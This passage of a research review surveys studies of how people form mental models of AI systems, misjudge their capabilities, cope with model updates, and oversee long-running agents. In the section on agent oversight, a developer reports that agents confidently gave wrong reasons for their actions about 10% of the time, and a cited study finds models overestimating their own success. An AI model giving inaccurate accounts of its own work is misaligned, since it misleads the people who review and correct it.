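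Both models also date from 2024. When GPT-4o could write out its answers, it got 97% of the physics questions and 99% of the elementary math questions right, so a skilled user would have almost nothing to add to a current model's answers on questions like these. The skill may still matter in work where the user has to define the problem, but these data can't show whether it does.

Experiments that randomly vary how well people understand the model would be better evidence. Rismani and colleagues ran one, and their better-informed participants made more errors. But it doesn't directly test Riedl and Weidmann's explanation, because the lesson didn't teach people to think about what the AI needed from them.

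General knowledge of AI has shown little benefit so far. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), people who knew more about AI identified more appliances, but the groups did not differ reliably on the other 19 measures. The paper suggests that such knowledge helps people judge an AI's output more than it helps them write prompts. With 20 measures, though, about one would cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

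### Guessing what a language model can do

People usually bring expectations to a new AI, and those formed by older technology can limit how they use it. Hoefer's *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (2025) describes 18 people who tried a calendar that used a language model to turn spoken accounts of their day into entries. Several spoke in short, stiff phrases because they expected it to work like Siri or Zoom's transcripts, although it could usually follow a rambling story. The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less technical experience talked to it more as they would to a friend.

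Hoefer also explains why it is hard to form an accurate picture of a language model. The same request can produce different replies, so users can't rely on patterns as they would with ordinary software. And because the model uses everyday language, people may think it is more like a human than it is.

After a few exchanges, users start to generalize about what a language model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these generalizations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they didn't change it. They changed it more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one, and a program trained on the responses estimated the chance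 of a change at 46% and 32%, respectively.

These inferences are often wrong. Seeing Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly made people more confident that it could solve an arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. They assumed that skill at one task meant skill at another, as Kelly and colleagues' participants did with trivia.

A more capable model can therefore be less useful to its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose there are ten questions of each of the three types. A user who sees the weaker model's limits gives it only the arithmetic and gets 10 right answers out of 10. The stronger model's user sees it handle the harder calculus, assumes it can do all the math, gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers. With the payoffs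 from Bansal and colleagues' game, 4 cents for a right answer and a loss of 16 for a wrong one, the weaker model earns 40 cents and the stronger one loses 80. If a wrong answer lost only 4 cents, the two models would earn the same amount.

To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with the trained program's predictions of what people expect. GPT-4 matched those expectations best for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who wants to be 99% sure. At the 99% level, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse than the others. The comparison also used predicted expectations, and nobody in the study actually chose which questions to give a model.

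People misjudge how much time an AI will save them even on short tasks, as the developers in METR's first trial did on longer ones. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected short tasks to take 43 seconds with an AI, but they took 86. Their predictions for working alone were closer: they expected 99 seconds and took 94. Part of the time with the AI went to the conversation itself, and 41% of the prompts were pasted from the instructions. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that AI help saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks but did not reliably save time on easy ones. A user who knew this would use the AI only for the hard tasks, but people expected it to help with both.

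Experience may not correct these beliefs. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people can go on overestimating or underestimating an AI because its true capability is hard to learn. It also points out that an AI's performance depends on the task and on how people use it. So someone who expects little from a language model may write short, vague prompts, get poor replies and conclude that they were right.

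### Reading confidence from the wording

Chatbot users usually see no confidence score, so they judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers and explanations from three language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right about half the time, and people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

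People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probability the model assigned to its answer was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. So the model's probabilities contained useful information about its reliability that was missing from its wording.

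Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without helping them tell which answers were correct. In the second experiment, some explanations ran to around 100 words and others said only something like "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People's estimates were more accurate when the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that it wrote "I am not sure" when the probability was low. Steyvers and colleagues worked out this effect afterwards by keeping only the responses in which wording and probability happened to agree.

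In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models predicted their chance of success before attempting 1,140 programming tasks, and every model tested overestimated it. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. A chatbot that reported its own predictions would therefore mislead users about its overall reliability, though it might still help them decide which answers to check.

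Matched wording did not lead to better decisions in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the AI's, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When participants chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

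## What happens to the user's understanding when the AI is updated or works on its own?

What a user learns about an AI's reliability applies to one version of it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The new version is more accurate, but the doctor will accept its mistakes because she has no reason to expect them.

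### Updates that break what users know

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to AI. Their compatibility score is the share of the cases the old AI got right that the new AI also gets right:

*C* = (cases both get right) / (cases the old AI gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

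In the defective-objects game, a lower compatibility score can reduce the team's earnings even when the new AI is more accurate. Suppose the old AI is right on 80 of 100 objects. A user who knows which 80 accepts those answers, computes the rest and earns $3.20. The new AI is right on 85 objects, including only 72 of the original 80, so the compatibility score is 90%. A user who goes on accepting its answers on the same 80 objects earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents, or $1.60, half as much as before.

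A user who fully learns the new error boundary earns $3.40 per 100 objects, only 20 cents more than before the update. A user who keeps using the old boundary earns $1.60 less than before on every 100 objects, and needs another 800 objects with the new boundary to earn that back. The eight new errors are easy to notice because each one costs 16 cents. The 13 objects that the AI newly gets right are easier to miss because the user is still working out those answers alone. A user who stops accepting the eight wrong answers but never starts accepting the 13 right ones earns $2.88, less than the $3.20 earned with the old AI.

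Bansal and colleagues tested this with their simulated AI, Marvin. Players completed 150 rounds, and for those who got an update, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after round 75. Some got a compatible update, which added no new kinds of error. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it used to get right. Compatible updates raised the team's score, while incompatible ones lowered it below the score of teams with no update. People therefore did better with a less accurate AI they knew than with a more accurate one they had to relearn. The experiment ended 75 rounds after the update, so it can't show whether teams would eventually have scored higher with the more accurate AI.

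Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every model, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Updates to a good AI should cause fewer new errors, because a score of 40% is possible only if at least one of the two models is wrong on more than a third of cases. Two models that are each right 80% of the time can't score below 75%.

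Standard training penalizes a model's mistakes without considering what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues added a term that does:

*L<sub>c</sub>* = *L* + *λD*.

*L* is the usual penalty, which grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. *D* equals *L* on cases the old model got right and zero on all others, and *λ* sets how much *D* counts. If *λ* is 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right is penalized twice as much as the same mistake on any other case. In the three prediction tasks, the new penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy fell more steeply.

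The penalty protects every case the old AI got right, including cases where no user trusted it. Protecting only the cases where a particular user trusts the AI would leave more room to improve it, but the developer would have to know that user's mental model.

### Showing users what has changed

If an update has to introduce new errors, the developer can still help users find them. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested ways to do this with 280 people. Participants corrected a simulated agent that collected colored balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, a program replaced the agent with whichever ready-made alternative best matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that the new agent could be better or worse.

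One group read only that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board on which the two agents' scores differed most.

When the new agent was worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. They seem to have assumed that because the agent had improved on a familiar board, it had improved everywhere. They also rated their demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, even though these demonstrations led to worse choices.

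The program had to score both agents to find the board with the largest difference, so it could simply have shown participants which agent was better. Developers of real systems often have no single score that captures what each user wants. They could still show users cases where the two versions disagree, which doesn't require knowing which version is right. Solomon and colleagues note that Amitai and Amir proposed this approach for comparing agents.

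### New language models every few months

Users of language models face this problem often. Google, for example, released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines what such updates do to answers that used to be right. Successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama followed identical instructions to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. An answer counted as right if it matched a human's grade exactly.

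Yu and colleagues report how many right answers each update lost. They say the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the old model's right answers, but that figure fits their other results only as a share of all answers. In that case, the update lost about half of the old model's right answers. Converting their other figures in the same way gives approximate compatibility scores. The ranges cover two sets of test questions.

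| Update | Right before | Right after | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 56–60% | 36–39% | about 50% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23–24% | 36–41% | about 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 47–59% | 54–62% | about 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45–52% | 47–51% | about 95% |

Llama 3.1 was far better at the task than Llama 3, but it misgraded more than a quarter of the items that Llama 3 had graded correctly. Randomness in the output doesn't explain such changes, since repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical scores. But a correct answer must match the human's grade exactly, so an answer one grade away counts as wrong.

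The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. The results in the table come from a fairly simple one. With a second prompt, which broke the grading into a series of questions, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised the share of right answers from 39% to 45% on one test set and from 50% to 51% on the other. Two users of the same model could therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions about whether an update had improved it for their own work.

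*Prompt Migration* (2025) argues that prompts have to change when the model does, and cites prompting guides as evidence that successive models behave differently. Users may adapt without being told to. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), people tried to reproduce a picture with either DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3. Those using DALL-E 3 were more likely to reuse and refine their earlier prompts.

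Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outside experiments in 2023 and 2024. They separated the wording of each request from its content and found that people settled into a few habitual ways of asking within three to five sessions.

Users seem to follow these habits less closely when they try a new model. Among 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 several times before trying GPT-4, the first requests to GPT-4 differed from the last requests to GPT-3.5 about as much as a new user's early requests differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that these users had started exploring again. But they had chosen to try GPT-4 on a site that offered the two models separately, and someone whose chatbot changes overnight may not know there is anything to explore.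 The logs also don't record whether the new wording worked better.

Users sometimes notice an update. Zhu and colleagues describe the backlash when OpenAI released GPT-5 and abruptly withdrew GPT-4o. Some users found their usual ways of prompting worked less well, and others missed the older model's warmer style.

None of these studies measured whether users learned where the new model fails. Biswas and colleagues found that people are slow to revise their estimates of an AI's accuracy, so they may be slow to learn this too. If so, some users may get a new version before they have learned where the old one fails.

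### When the AI works for hours

Users can see all of a single recommendation before they accept or reject it, but someone who returns to an agent after three hours has to find out what it did, what it assumed where the instructions left a gap, and which later steps depend on those assumptions. Knowing how reliable the agent is on a single step isn't enough to judge the finished work. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and go uncorrected.

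The Microsoft employees interviewed for *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* worked with several agents at once and had seen mistakes build up in this way. They described one agent's error carrying over into the next agent's work, agents stuck in unproductive loops, and processes too opaque for anyone to trace a mistake to its source.

Many of them pictured the agents as a team of experts, such as a product manager and an engineer, or as the trades on a building site. One compared the system to a business whose customers deal only with the front office and never see the back office at work. Others thought of agents as software functions, each with one input and a predictable output. Each comparison can mislead. Agents are less predictable than ordinary functions, and Saßmannshausen and Wagener argue that expectations from human teamwork don't fit generative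 AI. The front-office comparison does at least show that much of the system's work is hidden from the user.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they kept track of software agents. The developers set limits in advance, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete. They also planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. Many instead divided the job into pieces small enough to check one at a time. This greatly reduces what they have to keep track of, but it helps less the longer an agent works alone.

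Developers' accounts suggest what goes wrong when users lose track of an agent's work. One described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later in another. Another said their understanding of agent-written code was "very surface level" and had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When developers asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because the fix might have changed other parts of the code.

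To save time, some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both shortcuts can fail. A plan describes what the agent was going to do, and one developer said that agents gave wrong reasons for their actions about 10% of the time, always with confidence.

How much developers tried to understand agents' code depended on its purpose. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Another read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on this developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Such reliance is a reason to understand an agent's work even when it contains no mistakes.

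The interviews record what developers said they did, not how many errors they caught. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were frequent users. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

### Knowing the state of the work

Knowledge of what the agent has done is hard to place in Holstein and Satzger's framework. Someone could know the task, the agent's general reliability and their own strengths without knowing what the agent did this morning. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) distinguishes mental models, which are long-term knowledge that changes slowly, from situation awareness, which is knowledge of the facts of a present situation. People need mental models to interpret what they see, but they can have a good mental model and still not know what has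 happened.

Holstein and Satzger apply situation awareness to data about the task, but users of agents also need to be aware of the agent's own work. The review describes measuring situation awareness by stopping a simulation at intervals and quizzing the user about the state of the world. Researchers could similarly pause an agent and ask the user what it has changed and why.

The problem grows when several people share the work. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied two research teams and their own group, all of which had started using agents. They found that access to the same files was not enough to keep people and agents working from the same understanding.

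A small scientific team kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a shared store that agents could also read. Before starting an analysis, the team had an agent ask structured questions one at a time, and three people gave three different answers to one of them. The questions revealed disagreements that might otherwise have stayed hidden, but much of the discussion that settled them was never recorded in the store. When one person handed an agent's analysis to another, the analysis often showed what the agent had done but not why.

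Members of a machine-learning team understood the same goals slightly differently and often didn't notice until their next meeting. They reported that agents made this worse, because the team produced more work than any one member understood. Lindley and colleagues kept their own goals, plans and meeting transcripts in one place for people and agents to use. The stored goals often stayed the same while the group's thinking changed, but agents read those goals first. The store held 186 transcripts, which made it hard to tell which information an agent was using.

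The researchers describe a cycle in which collaborators build a shared understanding to act on, act on it, diverge in their understanding and have to rebuild it. They suggest that systems should prompt people to rebuild it when a mistaken assumption would be hard to undo, such as at a handover. Nobody has tested this yet. The evidence for the cycle comes from a few small groups, one of them the researchers' own, and they used AI to help analyze it.

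### Should the AI have a model of the user?

Andrews and colleagues argue that in human-AI teams, people need a mental model of the AI and the AI needs a model of the people. Similar mental models help human teams because members can predict what the others need. An agent with a good model of its user could ask about the choices that matter to that user and point out which of its assumptions they are least likely to expect.

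Simple models of users already exist, such as the program in *Who Should I Trust* that estimated each participant's chance of being right. An update that avoids new errors in cases where a particular user trusts the AI would also need a model of that user.

General-purpose language models did less than people to build common ground in a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, cited by Lindley and colleagues. Writing the context down for agents may not solve this. Lindley and colleagues also cite Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that context files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally help them complete tasks.

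Andrews and colleagues themselves also raise a more basic objection, that inconsistent terms and the lack of effective measures are holding the idea back. Even with people, a researcher measures only a model of the user's mental model, and the questions can change the mental model itself. For example, asking how trustworthy an AI is may make the user more skeptical.

It is unclear what to measure in an AI. A language model could rate pairs of statements, as the soldiers in Lim and Klein's study did, but its ratings may not reflect what drives its actions. Lindley and colleagues avoid this question by using "understands" for an agent only as shorthand for the representations it keeps and the actions it takes.

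It is also unclear whether the two models should match, since Holstein and Satzger warn about users who come to judge as the AI does. Lindley and colleagues accept that collaborators may know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. On that view, a similarity score would measure the wrong thing.

Researchers could test whether a user and an AI can predict each other without first settling whether the AI has a mental model, which may make this easier to study. They could ask users what an agent will do next and where it will go wrong, and ask the AI which of its answers the user will accept and which assumptions will surprise them. They could then check both sets of predictions against what happens.
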